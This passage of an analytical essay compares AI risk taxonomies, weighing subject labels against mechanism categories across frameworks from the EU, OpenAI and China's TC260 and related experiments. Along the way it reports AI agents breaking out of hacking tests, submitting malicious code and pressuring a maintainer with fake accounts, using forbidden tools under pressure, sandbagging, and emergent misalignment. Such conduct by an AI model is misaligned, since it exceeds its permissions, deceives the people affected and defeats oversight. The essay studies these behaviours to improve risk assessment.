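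Chin cites psychiatry as a precedent for combining dimensions with categories, but the parallel is loose because a dimension in HiTOP is a continuous score, whereas each of Chin's dimensions has two or three possible codes plus "Variable". Two bioweapon plots could both get the code "combination of humans and AI" even if AI does one step in ten in the first and nine in ten in the second. The scheme therefore loses information about degree, as a yes-or-no diagnosis does.

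### From codes to safeguards

Chin attaches countermeasures to the codes. Those for intentional harm include checking customers' identities and protecting the model against theft, and those for harm from several agents include mapping how the agents interact. For non-linear harm, Chin suggests methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions between parts of a system as well as broken parts.

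The attack on Hugging Face shows how this could help. Chin codes cyber offence as "single agent", but about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages before many of them joined the attack. An analyst who coded the incident itself rather than its label would enter "AI" for entity and "multiple" for polarity. Those codes lead to closer tracking of what agents do and a map of the channels between them. This is sensible advice for OpenAI whether the incident counts as cyber offence or loss of control.

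However, the analyst has the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, so anyone who coded the test beforehand would probably have entered "single agent" and missed the relevant safeguard. This is a problem for premise 4, which requires people to identify a mechanism before any harm occurs.

Risks with similar codes can also arise through very different processes. Chin says AI-enabled surveillance by an authoritarian government has dimensions similar to those of CBRN risks. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might stop a bioweapon, but it would not prevent surveillance. Chin recommends identity checks on customers for intentional misuse in general, but these achieve little if the customer is the government and the developer is willing to sell to it. Most of the seven dimensions are causal factors like those in the MIT repository, and they leave out the activities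 that connect one stage of a harm to the next.

Chin describes some of those activities separately, in "risk pathway" models that trace a hazard through an event to its consequences. In the biological example, a developer releases a tool for designing biological agents, and a malicious user designs, produces and releases a pathogen with its help. Safeguards can limit what the tool can do early in the pathway, or make a pandemic less likely or less severe later on.

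For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that is good at many tasks. Most people want such AI, so Chin puts most of the safeguards later in the process, such as managing how society adopts AI and meeting the needs of people who lose their jobs. For sudden loss of control, nearly all the safeguards come early, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. So although both risks concern human control, sudden loss calls mainly for action by developers and gradual loss largely for social policy. The pathway models lead to more specific advice than the codes, but Chin works through only one scenario for each risk, and the scenario for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction.

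The seven dimensions don't include speed or reversibility, although two of the risks have "sudden" and "gradual" in their names. Chin also assigns no probabilities or severities. An analyst can use the scheme to look for safeguards, but it contains no forecasts to check against later losses.

### Attributes in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice does include speed and reversibility. It applies to companies whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly meaning large-scale risk that is specific to the most advanced models. Chin takes six characteristics of such risks from the Code:

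- The risk is specific to advanced capabilities.
- Its impact is significant.
- It has high velocity, so harm can arrive faster than people can respond.
- It compounds or cascades, setting off further harms.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- Its impact is asymmetric, meaning that a few people or events can cause disproportionately large harm.

"Asymmetric impact" is unrelated to information asymmetry. A lone attacker who shuts down a power grid has an asymmetric impact even if the grid's operators know exactly what is happening.

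The bank fraud, in which an AI model poses as the bank's security team, combines several of the attributes that the Code lists for systemic risks. It is fast, the money is hard to recover, and a small gang can rob thousands of customers. It might even cascade, if customers began to ignore the bank's genuine warnings. But the experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk, insist that a risk must also be specific to advanced capabilities, and they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. A model well behind the frontier can write a convincing message from a bank, so the fraud would probably fall outside the Code.

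The characteristics help a company identify risks beyond the four it must assess anyway: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Suppose a company finds that its model could let a few traders destabilise a stock market within minutes. None of the four domain labels obviously covers this risk, but its attributes of high velocity, cascading effects and asymmetric impact are all reasons to assess it.

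The mandatory list still consists mostly of domain labels. The exception is "loss of control", which describes what goes wrong and could happen in any subject area. Fixed labels appeal to regulators because it is easier to check whether a company has assessed cyber offence than whether it has searched diligently enough for high-velocity risks.

The Code has no formula for combining the characteristics, so two companies could weigh them differently and identify different risks. Where the relevant appendix is unclear, signatories agree to interpret it in light of the probability and severity of harm, among other things. That is sensible, but it means someone must estimate severity separately from the attributes meant to indicate it.

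The Code could eventually produce evidence about how well companies forecast capabilities. For each systemic risk with defined tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Researchers could later compare these estimates with what happened, but the comparison would not show how well companies forecast harm.

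### OpenAI's five criteria

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI used causes and attributes to decide which capabilities belonged on its main list. A capability became a "Tracked Category" only if the risk it created met all five of these criteria:

1. **Plausible:** Someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
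3. **Severe:** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new:** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it.

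The criteria combine several ways of describing a risk. "Plausible" requires something close to a mechanism, while "instantaneous or irremediable" concerns speed and irreversibility. "Measurable" depends more on the state of testing than on the risk itself, so a very dangerous capability could stay off the main list because nobody knows how to test for it.

A harm meets the last criterion if it is either sudden or permanent, so the criterion excludes only harms that are both slow and remediable. Excluding them is a reasonable way to save effort, provided that somebody notices these harms and remedies them.

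Speed also helps explain why OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own category. The company described the risk as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" and considered it potentially irremediable. Its concern is that new capabilities could emerge faster than its staff can oversee them, so the category is about relative speed even though its label looks like a subject area.

OpenAI studies five other capabilities, which it calls "Research Categories", without setting formal thresholds for them. One of them, nuclear and radiological, is a subject area. The other four can affect several subject areas at once. In sandbagging, for example, a model performs differently on a test than it would in real use, perhaps by hiding what it can do. This could invalidate a test for biological capabilities as easily as one for hacking. If OpenAI finds sandbagging that it cannot overcome, it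 plans to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability. This response addresses an information asymmetry between the model and its testers, and it works the same way in any subject.

OpenAI also considers causes when it chooses safeguards within a tracked category. Staff first identify the ways a severe harm could happen, then select safeguards for each and decide how to measure whether they work. The framework separates harm by a malicious user from harm by a misaligned model that acts on its own. Against a malicious user, OpenAI can train the model to refuse, monitor how people use it, or restrict access to trusted customers. Against a misaligned model, it can oversee the model's actions and limit its permissions. OpenAI uses the domain label to decide which threshold applies, but it chooses safeguards largely by this causal distinction.

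### Why persuasion left the list

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk from 2023 until April 2025. It said it dropped the category because the risks did not fit its criteria and many needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that it would handle them in other ways. These included banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigating influence operations, and supporting laws and technical standards that help people identify AI-made content.

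OpenAI did not specify which of the five criteria persuasion failed, but it was most likely severity, because OpenAI's explanation refers to the definition of severe harm. False rumours rarely cause thousands of deaths that anyone can trace to them. The last criterion may also have counted against persuasion, since influence usually builds gradually and people can publish corrections.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected that people an AI has persuaded may not want the harm undone. Fraud victims usually ask the bank to recover their money. But if an AI convinces voters to abolish an independent court, those voters may resist any attempt to restore it, even though restoring it would require their support.

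The objection shows that "feasible measures to remediate" is ambiguous, because "feasible" could mean that a correction is technically possible or that it is likely to happen. An analyst who uses the first meaning would call the harm remediable, while one who uses the second might not. Mowshowitz's argument establishes that persuasion can weaken the process that would correct its effects, but not that most persuasion is permanent. People do change their minds, and those who were never persuaded can organise against the result.

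The case for excluding gradual risks can depend on how much of the harm society later reverses. Suppose a sudden risk has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 in a given year, and a gradual risk has a 30% chance of causing a loss of 100, with both losses large enough to count as severe. The expected losses are 10 and 30. If society later reverses 80% of the gradual harm, the lasting expected loss from it is only 6, and a company has good reason to concentrate on the sudden risk. If persuaded people block most corrections and society reverses only 20%, the lasting expected loss is 24, and excluding the gradual risk looks like a mistake.

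Three months later, the EU made the opposite decision from OpenAI and included harmful manipulation among the four mandatory risks. Google DeepMind then announced in September 2025 that it was expanding its risk domains, and its framework now covers harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*).

Different beliefs about how fast and how reversible manipulation is could explain only part of these decisions. Google DeepMind also expects the harm to build up slowly and society to resist it, but gives manipulation a threshold anyway. OpenAI's 2025 framework, by contrast, excluded from tracking any risk that was both slow and remediable. The EU's characteristics count towards including a risk, and manipulation is on the mandatory list regardless of how a company scores it.

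OpenAI includes harmful manipulation in the framework it wrote for regulators but excludes it in another document. The attributes of manipulation are presumably the same in both, so the difference must come from what each document is for.

Organisations can therefore reach opposite verdicts on risks with similar attributes if they use different rules for turning attributes into decisions. This suggests that replacing domain labels with attributes wouldn't be enough to settle disputes about which risks belong on a list. People would also have to agree on how much harm is enough, how much weight slow harms deserve and who should deal with them. The different verdicts aren't evidence against using speed or reversibility to forecast severity, because none of these organisations published forecasts that disagreed.

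### China's framework: where a risk arises

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks by where they arise. TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, and it prepared the framework under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It has three main categories:

- **Inherent risks** come from weaknesses in models, algorithms, data, and computing facilities. Examples are a model that invents facts and training data that an attacker has tampered with.
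- **Application risks** arise when people put AI to use. They include agents that misuse their permissions, robots that injure someone because of a faulty sensor, and AI-assisted cyberattacks.
- **Derivative risks** are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

The technical countermeasures follow the same three-part division, so a developer or a business that uses AI can look up the risks closest to its own work. But the categories are not purely causal. The application risks have separate headings for cyberattacks, agents and robots, and the last two are types of system. The inherent risks include foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software. These controls have more to do with politics than with any flaw in the technology.

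Events like the attack on Hugging Face have no single place in this scheme either. The framework's section on inherent risks describes models that exploited flaws in a test environment to improve their scores, escaped their isolation and broke into real outside systems. Its section on application risks also describes advanced models that broke out of test environments and connected to outside networks. Sorting by origin produces the same overlap as sorting by subject, because the harm required both a model that would break rules and an environment that allowed it to.

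The two descriptions draw attention to different safeguards. The passage on inherent risks emphasises whether people can still control, interrupt and accurately test a model. The passage on application risks emphasises what happens when an agent is allowed to run programs and use a network but is poorly isolated and monitored. A safety team would want to read both. The overlap is a problem mainly for someone who wants to count incidents by category or make one office responsible for each category.

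The framework classifies risks and separately grades them by the setting in which people use the AI, how capable it is, and how widely people use it. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the committee introduced grading principles in the 2025 version. Separate grades are useful because frauds with the same steps can differ greatly in size, and an analyst can judge the likely loss partly from the scale of use. However, the three factors don't explicitly include speed or reversibility, so a slow, repairable error and a fast, permanent one could get the same grade if they occurred in equally capable systems used in the same setting and on the same scale.

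The committee's scheme is based on causes, but it has still needed regular updates as the technology has changed, much as OpenAI and Anthropic have had to rewrite their own lists. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview with Chinese state television, that version 1.0 concentrated on inherent and application risks and that version 2.0 gave more attention to derivative risks, such as effects on employment. Version 3.0 lists agents and robots separately because their actions in software can now affect the physical world.

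Wen describes the framework as non-binding guidance, although regulators can refer to it when they judge a company. Parts of it may become more formal. China Briefing reports that TC260 released a draft national standard in July 2026 for classifying and grading the security of AI applications. If regulators apply those grades to many systems and record what later goes wrong, researchers could check whether systems with higher grades cause more harm.

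Some risks will still not belong clearly to any one office. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of China's internet regulator, calls for better coordination across fields in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio. Wang is most concerned about complex risks where AI overlaps with data security and personal information protection, and says the rules and technical tools for handling them need strengthening.

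## Whether AI capabilities and failures follow subject lines

Chin, OpenAI and TC260 chose their categories mostly by reasoning about how AI could cause harm, but researchers can also run experiments on the models. Premise 3 of the argument for mechanism categories is that hazards under different labels often share a mechanism. If that mechanism is inside the model, changing how the model behaves in one subject area should also change how it behaves in others.

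The argument for classifying AI risks by mechanism involves three claims. The first is that abilities in different subjects improve together, so a model that gets better at biology also gets better at hacking. The second is that bad tendencies spread across subjects, so a model that learns to deceive people about money also deceives them about other things. The third is that the resulting harms unfold through similar steps in the real world, which the same safeguard could interrupt. The argument depends most on the third claim, but nearly all the experiments concern the first two.

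### One general factor

Researchers use factor analysis to find out whether scores on many tests reflect a few underlying abilities, much as HiTOP's developers look for symptoms that occur together. In the simplest version, model i has a general ability gᵢ, and its score on benchmark j (a standardised test) is

xᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

The loading λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark depends on general ability, and eᵢⱼ is everything else that affects the score. If the scores are standardized, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. If two programming tests correlate much more strongly than their loadings imply, researchers may need to add a second factor for programming.

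Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, covering 96 model configurations (models with particular reasoning settings) that had scores on all 12 chosen benchmarks. The benchmarks included tests of academic knowledge, scientific programming, following instructions and simulated professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a standard rule for choosing the number of factors kept only one. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared.

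Other recent studies also find one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks, though the scores come from the same leaderboard operator that Zhu used. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70%, but finds that up to three factors explain more than they would in random data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, from only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also finds almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge, although that figure may come from very few models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an earlier analysis that needed three factors to explain the variation among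 29 models: language modelling, comprehension and reasoning.

Part of the general factor reflects the models' release dates. Newer models tend to be better at everything because developers increase computing power and improve data and training together. After Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 33.

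Zhu also tried to predict each model's score on a benchmark of professional work from its scores on 11 other benchmarks. A simple average of those scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, but with decision-tree methods the simple average did better. A company could therefore forecast much of a model's performance on a new test from its general ability, and might gain a little from knowing which kinds of task it does best.

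None of Zhu's 12 benchmarks tests specifically for dangerous abilities. If hazardous skills also depend on general ability, a model approaching a capability threshold in one risk category is probably approaching others too, and companies should expect to need several sets of safeguards at about the same time. But the general factor doesn't show that one mechanism inside the model produces all these skills. Rich countries tend to have both better railways and better hospitals, but closing a hospital doesn't delay the trains. To find out whether two abilities depend on each other, researchers have to remove one and see what happens to the other.

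### Removing one subject from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. The stronger filter discarded documents that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training data. The weaker filter sent some of the flagged documents to a second program, which kept those it classified as harmless.

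The researchers tested the models on harmless multiple-choice biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They had trained the unfiltered model until it answered about 50% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The filtered models did much worse on these questions, but their unrelated abilities did not measurably decline.

The gap was also hard to close with further training. People who download a model can train it on any text, and a few hundred steps usually undo existing safeguards. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, and none of the defences withstood an attack that combined this with further training.

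These models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and multiple-choice questions test knowledge better than laboratory skill. Later evidence on durability is less encouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open protein models was effective and selective, but that the effects did not necessarily survive further training.

Hacking skill seems harder to remove. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

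A likely reason for the difference is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot wants its model to do well, whereas much of the knowledge in the biology test appears mainly in specialised documents. The comparison is loose, because the two teams used different models, filters and tests. But it suggests that a model's biological knowledge is fairly separate from the rest of what it knows, while its cyber skills overlap with skills that nobody would want to remove.

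Both teams filtered training data by subject, which is more practical than filtering by mechanism. A filter can look for words such as "pathogen", but there is no comparable list of words for deception, and removing every example of deception would mean discarding most novels and much historical writing.

### How misbehaviour spreads

A model's willingness to cause harm is distinct from its ability to do so, and it can spread from one subject to unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money, told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it in many models by training them on other narrow data, such as bad medical or financial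 advice.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a replication in which researchers trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then added a pattern of internal activity that they had found to be associated with honesty in the original model. Depending on the method, this cut the rate of misaligned answers to 24.2% or 20.8% and raised the honesty score above its original level. Correcting for dishonesty thus removed up to about half of the misalignment caused by training on financial advice, as one would expect if dishonesty and misalignment had a partly common cause.

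In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with eight open models and 13 sets of harmful training data. They used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. To count only misbehaviour that had spread beyond the training subject, they left out items on that subject. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models hardly changed.

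They expressed each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate of a misbehaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards. A rise from 20% to 60% gives Δ = 0.5. The average for a model, across all the behaviours and datasets, ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relationship to the model's size. The researchers suspect that the lowest figure reflects a training method that had little effect on that model's unusual design. The highest belongs to a model that also lost some general ability, so part of its score may be incompetence.

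The misbehaviour spread unevenly. Averaged over the eight models, Δ was 0.43 for deception but only 0.05 for CBRN risks, perhaps because developers train models especially hard to refuse questions about weapons. A company that saw a model become more deceptive would have good reason to test the model's honesty on other subjects, but much less reason to expect it to help users with weapons.

Models with the same overall misalignment score could misbehave in different ways. Most earlier studies summarised misalignment as a single rate, often from eight questions that Betley and colleagues devised. That rate tracked the total amount of misbehaviour well, but it left 40.5% of the variation in the models' behaviour profiles unexplained. Among 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. "Misaligned" is therefore too broad a label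 to show which behaviour needs attention, much as a diagnosis of major depression can cover two patients who share only one symptom. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset and relied on other AI models to judge the answers, so some of these differences may not replicate.

Nobody yet knows why narrow training has such broad effects. One explanation is that the training strengthens a "persona", a pattern of internal activity that resembles a bad character. Other explanations involve the intent implied by the training data, or the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues note that the evidence for each explanation comes from a different combination of data, models and methods, so researchers cannot yet compare them fairly.

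Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a common cause inside the models and found that narrow training shifted a model's internal activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, with moderate to high overlap. The model's internal response to a question before the harmful training also helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards. If this finding holds more widely, developers could estimate in advance where a fault will spread. Such estimates would be close to what premise 4 requires, but they would cover a fault in a model rather than a whole chain of events leading to harm.

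Good behaviour can spread too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test also improved its test score, but not its results in separate audits. Whether a tendency carries over to very different situations therefore depends on the training.

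### Willingness to cause harm in four subjects

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested how likely 12 existing models were to take harmful shortcuts, whereas emergent misalignment experiments deliberately make a model worse. Its scenarios covered biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and "self-proliferation", in which an AI system copies itself or gathers resources for itself.

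In each scenario, a model had a task and two simulated tools for completing it. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and explained its consequences, but the safe tool always returned an error. The model then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline or the company's finances. On average, models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any of these messages and in 46.9% by the end.

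| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Self-proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 6.7% | 11.7% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 4.3% | 10.3% | 31.3% | 17.4% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 28.2% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5% | 74.1% | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| Average of all 12 models | 34.1% | 43.5% | 55.5% | 52.8% |

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that safety weaknesses are "highly domain-specific", and some of their figures support this. For example, o4-mini used a forbidden tool about seven times as often in cybersecurity as in biology. The researchers suggest that models may find shortcuts more readily in cybersecurity because they were trained on so much code, and that developers may not have trained them to refuse self-proliferation.

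But the same scores vary more between models than between subjects. The averages for the four subjects differ by at most 21 percentage points, whereas the overall scores of the 12 models range from 10.5% to 79.0%. A model that often gave in on one subject usually gave in on the others. The correlation between the biology and cybersecurity scores is about 0.92, so the cybersecurity scores account for about 85% of the variation in the biology scores.

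Some of this agreement probably comes from the design of the test. It used the same kinds of scenario and pressure in all four subjects, so a model that reacts badly when a tool keeps failing would score badly in all of them. A dozen models is also a small sample, and several came from the same company. The correlation would be more convincing if it held between tests that different researchers had designed for each subject.

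The researchers also found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between a model's tendency to use the forbidden tools and its general ability, as measured by a popular ranking. Abilities may therefore rise together without bad tendencies rising too. This matters for capability thresholds because two models that reach the same threshold can pose very different risks when they act on their own.

Two other results point to causes that have little to do with subject. The models agreed in more than 99% of cases that the rules did not allow the harmful tool, so they rarely failed because they didn't know the rules. When the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names but left the warnings in place, o4-mini's overall score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Its earlier restraint apparently depended a good deal on the tools' alarming names, a weakness that a developer would want to correct in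 every subject at once.

### A catalogue of faults

In *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) proposes classifying faults in AI models by cause, in the manner of medical case reports. M-CARE consists of a standard form for describing a fault and a catalogue of 20 cases in five categories. One category covers faults that come from training a model to please people, and another covers instructions that override a model's usual behaviour.

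Jeong sorts model faults by cause because the same symptom can need different treatment. Two models may both state falsehoods, one because its training data contained errors and the other because its instructions lead it to answer even when it is unsure. New instructions could fix the second model but not the first. Premise 2 applies the same reasoning to harms in the world.

The catalogue has had little validation so far, and Jeong describes its categories as a working hypothesis. Most of the cases are on the lowest two of its four evidence levels, and these levels do not measure reliability. Only one case includes a controlled experiment, and no independent team has replicated any of the cases. In the experiment, instructions changed how models behaved in five games, but the effect ranged from 0.10 to 0.75 on Jeong's index, depending on the game. Even a fault with a known cause can therefore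 be much worse in some settings than in others.

### One incident under three labels

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some AI agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

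Three of the usual labels fit this case. The malicious code belongs under cyber, the fake accounts under manipulation, and the decision to go outside the task under loss of control. The agent used manipulation as a step in a cyberattack, which it attempted because it was pursuing its task in an unauthorised way.

AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, which makes the figures a poor guide to ordinary use.

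The agents acted this way to complete their task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led them to believe that no legitimate solution existed, much as many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks. But agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI later replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. PropensityBench found a similar gap between what models say about the rules and what they do.

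Models from more than one company have this problem. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Anthropic has found four other incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during hacking tests. The company had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Some of the common causes therefore lie in how people set up the tests rather than in the models.

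AISI's remedies mostly apply to any subject area. AISI is limiting which parts of the internet agents can reach, monitoring tests while they run, and checking that every task has a legitimate solution. Those measures would be just as sensible for an agent ordering laboratory supplies. But the final barrier, a software maintainer who recognised suspicious code, did depend on the subject. If an agent had tried to order dangerous DNA, the equivalent barrier would have been a supplier that screens its orders.

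Harms with the same cause inside a model can still unfold differently. The same disregard for limits could lead one agent to attack a software project and another to order DNA for a pathogen. A developer could try to prevent both with the same training. But the harm from the software attack would depend on who installs the code and how quickly they can remove it, while the biological harm would depend on laboratory work and how the pathogen spreads. An analyst would need to know about these later steps to forecast how severe each harm would be.

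The incidents so far are not enough to show how often such later steps coincide. The Hugging Face attack, AISI's case and the four that Anthropic found all began in hacking tests, where testers often switch off safeguards and sometimes allow internet access. Nobody has recorded a comparable set of incidents from biological or persuasion tests, so it is unclear whether the same tendencies would lead to harm there or something particular to those subjects would prevent it.

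## The case for subject labels, and how to compare the two

The last barrier in AISI's July 2026 incident was a software maintainer who recognised malicious code. A specialist in infectious disease would probably have missed it, and the maintainer would be no better at assessing a list of DNA sequences. Anyone who wants to replace domain labels with mechanism categories has to explain where this specialist knowledge would come from.

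### What subject labels do well

Most people who understand a threat in detail work in one field. A virologist knows which laboratory steps beginners fail at, can write test questions about them, and can tell whether a model's answer would work in practice. Safeguards are often specific to a field too. A DNA supplier needs a list of dangerous sequences, and developers can filter training data for biology more easily than for deception.

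The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk concerned. Suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate, a published test for that risk, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. Outside evaluators also need "significant domain expertise". A company that searches early and finds no suitable outside evaluators can proceed without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

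A defender of mechanism categories can reply that the Code ties expertise to a risk, which need not be a subject area. Loss of control is one of the Code's four mandatory risks but has no long-established discipline, and equivalent experience counts under the Code where a field is "nascent". People can also specialise in a mechanism, as auditors do in information asymmetry, whether they audit hospitals or shipping companies. However, expertise in a mechanism adds to knowledge of a field but doesn't replace it. An auditor who suspects a hospital of billing for unnecessary operations still has to ask a doctor which ones were necessary.

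Laws and agencies are also organised by field. The officials who inspect laboratories usually have no authority over computer networks, so a category for "fast-spreading harms" might have no inspector. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares newer AI laws and finds that they depend less on subject. Under the EU's AI Act, companies have two days to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. California's law covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody has been harmed, and New York has adopted the same definition. Irreversibility and deception therefore already have legal consequences, whatever the subject. But these rules only govern reporting, and public health officials would still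 have to contain an incident that involved a pathogen.

Subject labels also make promises easier to enforce. A company that promises to test for cyber risk cannot easily claim that hacking was outside the promise, whereas a promise to test for "hazards involving information asymmetry" leaves more room for argument. Subject labels also cover routes to harm that nobody has foreseen, which a list of known mechanisms would omit. A biosecurity team, for example, is responsible for any way a model might help start a pandemic.

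This may be the strongest argument for subject labels, though making someone responsible for a subject doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the unforeseen route. OpenAI, for example, had a cyber category when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Mechanism categories can also cover subjects that nobody listed, such as the stock-market risk that fits none of the EU's four labels.

### How much easier are labels to apply?

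Some labels overlap even when their authors define them carefully. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed experts about 24 risks, including "weapons & cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". They concede that an AI system that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

Few studies have measured agreement on subjects and causes side by side. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. They collected 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed or endangered children, and coded each one by type of harm and by "failure mode", meaning what most directly went wrong. On a sample of 150 incidents, agreement between two coders was 0.73 for harm and 0.67 for failure mode, on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. By convention, scores between 0.67 and 0.80 support only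 tentative conclusions. The type of harm was a little easier to code, but it is not quite the same as a domain label.

Good records can make causes much easier to code. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 service failures into four root causes, such as infrastructure failures and operational failures. When the researchers coded 31 of them again, kappa was 0.89. These coders chose from only four categories, followed an agreed rulebook and worked on incidents that had already happened. People who code a hazard before any harm, as premise 4 requires, have much less information.

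### Crossing the two in a grid

One compromise is to use both schemes in a grid, with subject areas as the rows and mechanisms as the columns. A biologist can then be responsible for one row, while someone looking for safeguards shared across subjects reads down a column. Sidhu and colleagues see no conflict between taxonomies of causes and of harms, because one describes why an incident happened and the other describes the harm it did.

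Jiao and colleagues' double coding works much like a grid, and three of their cases show why it can help. In Spain, pupils used an app to make fake nude images of classmates. In the United States, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Also in the United States, a school's detection system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, which led armed police to handcuff a student. The label "child safety" would cover all three cases, but the researchers recommend a different safeguard for each. An image generator could require the consent of the person depicted. A chatbot's developer could monitor whole conversations and alert someone to signs of self-harm. A school could have a person check the alarm before calling armed police.

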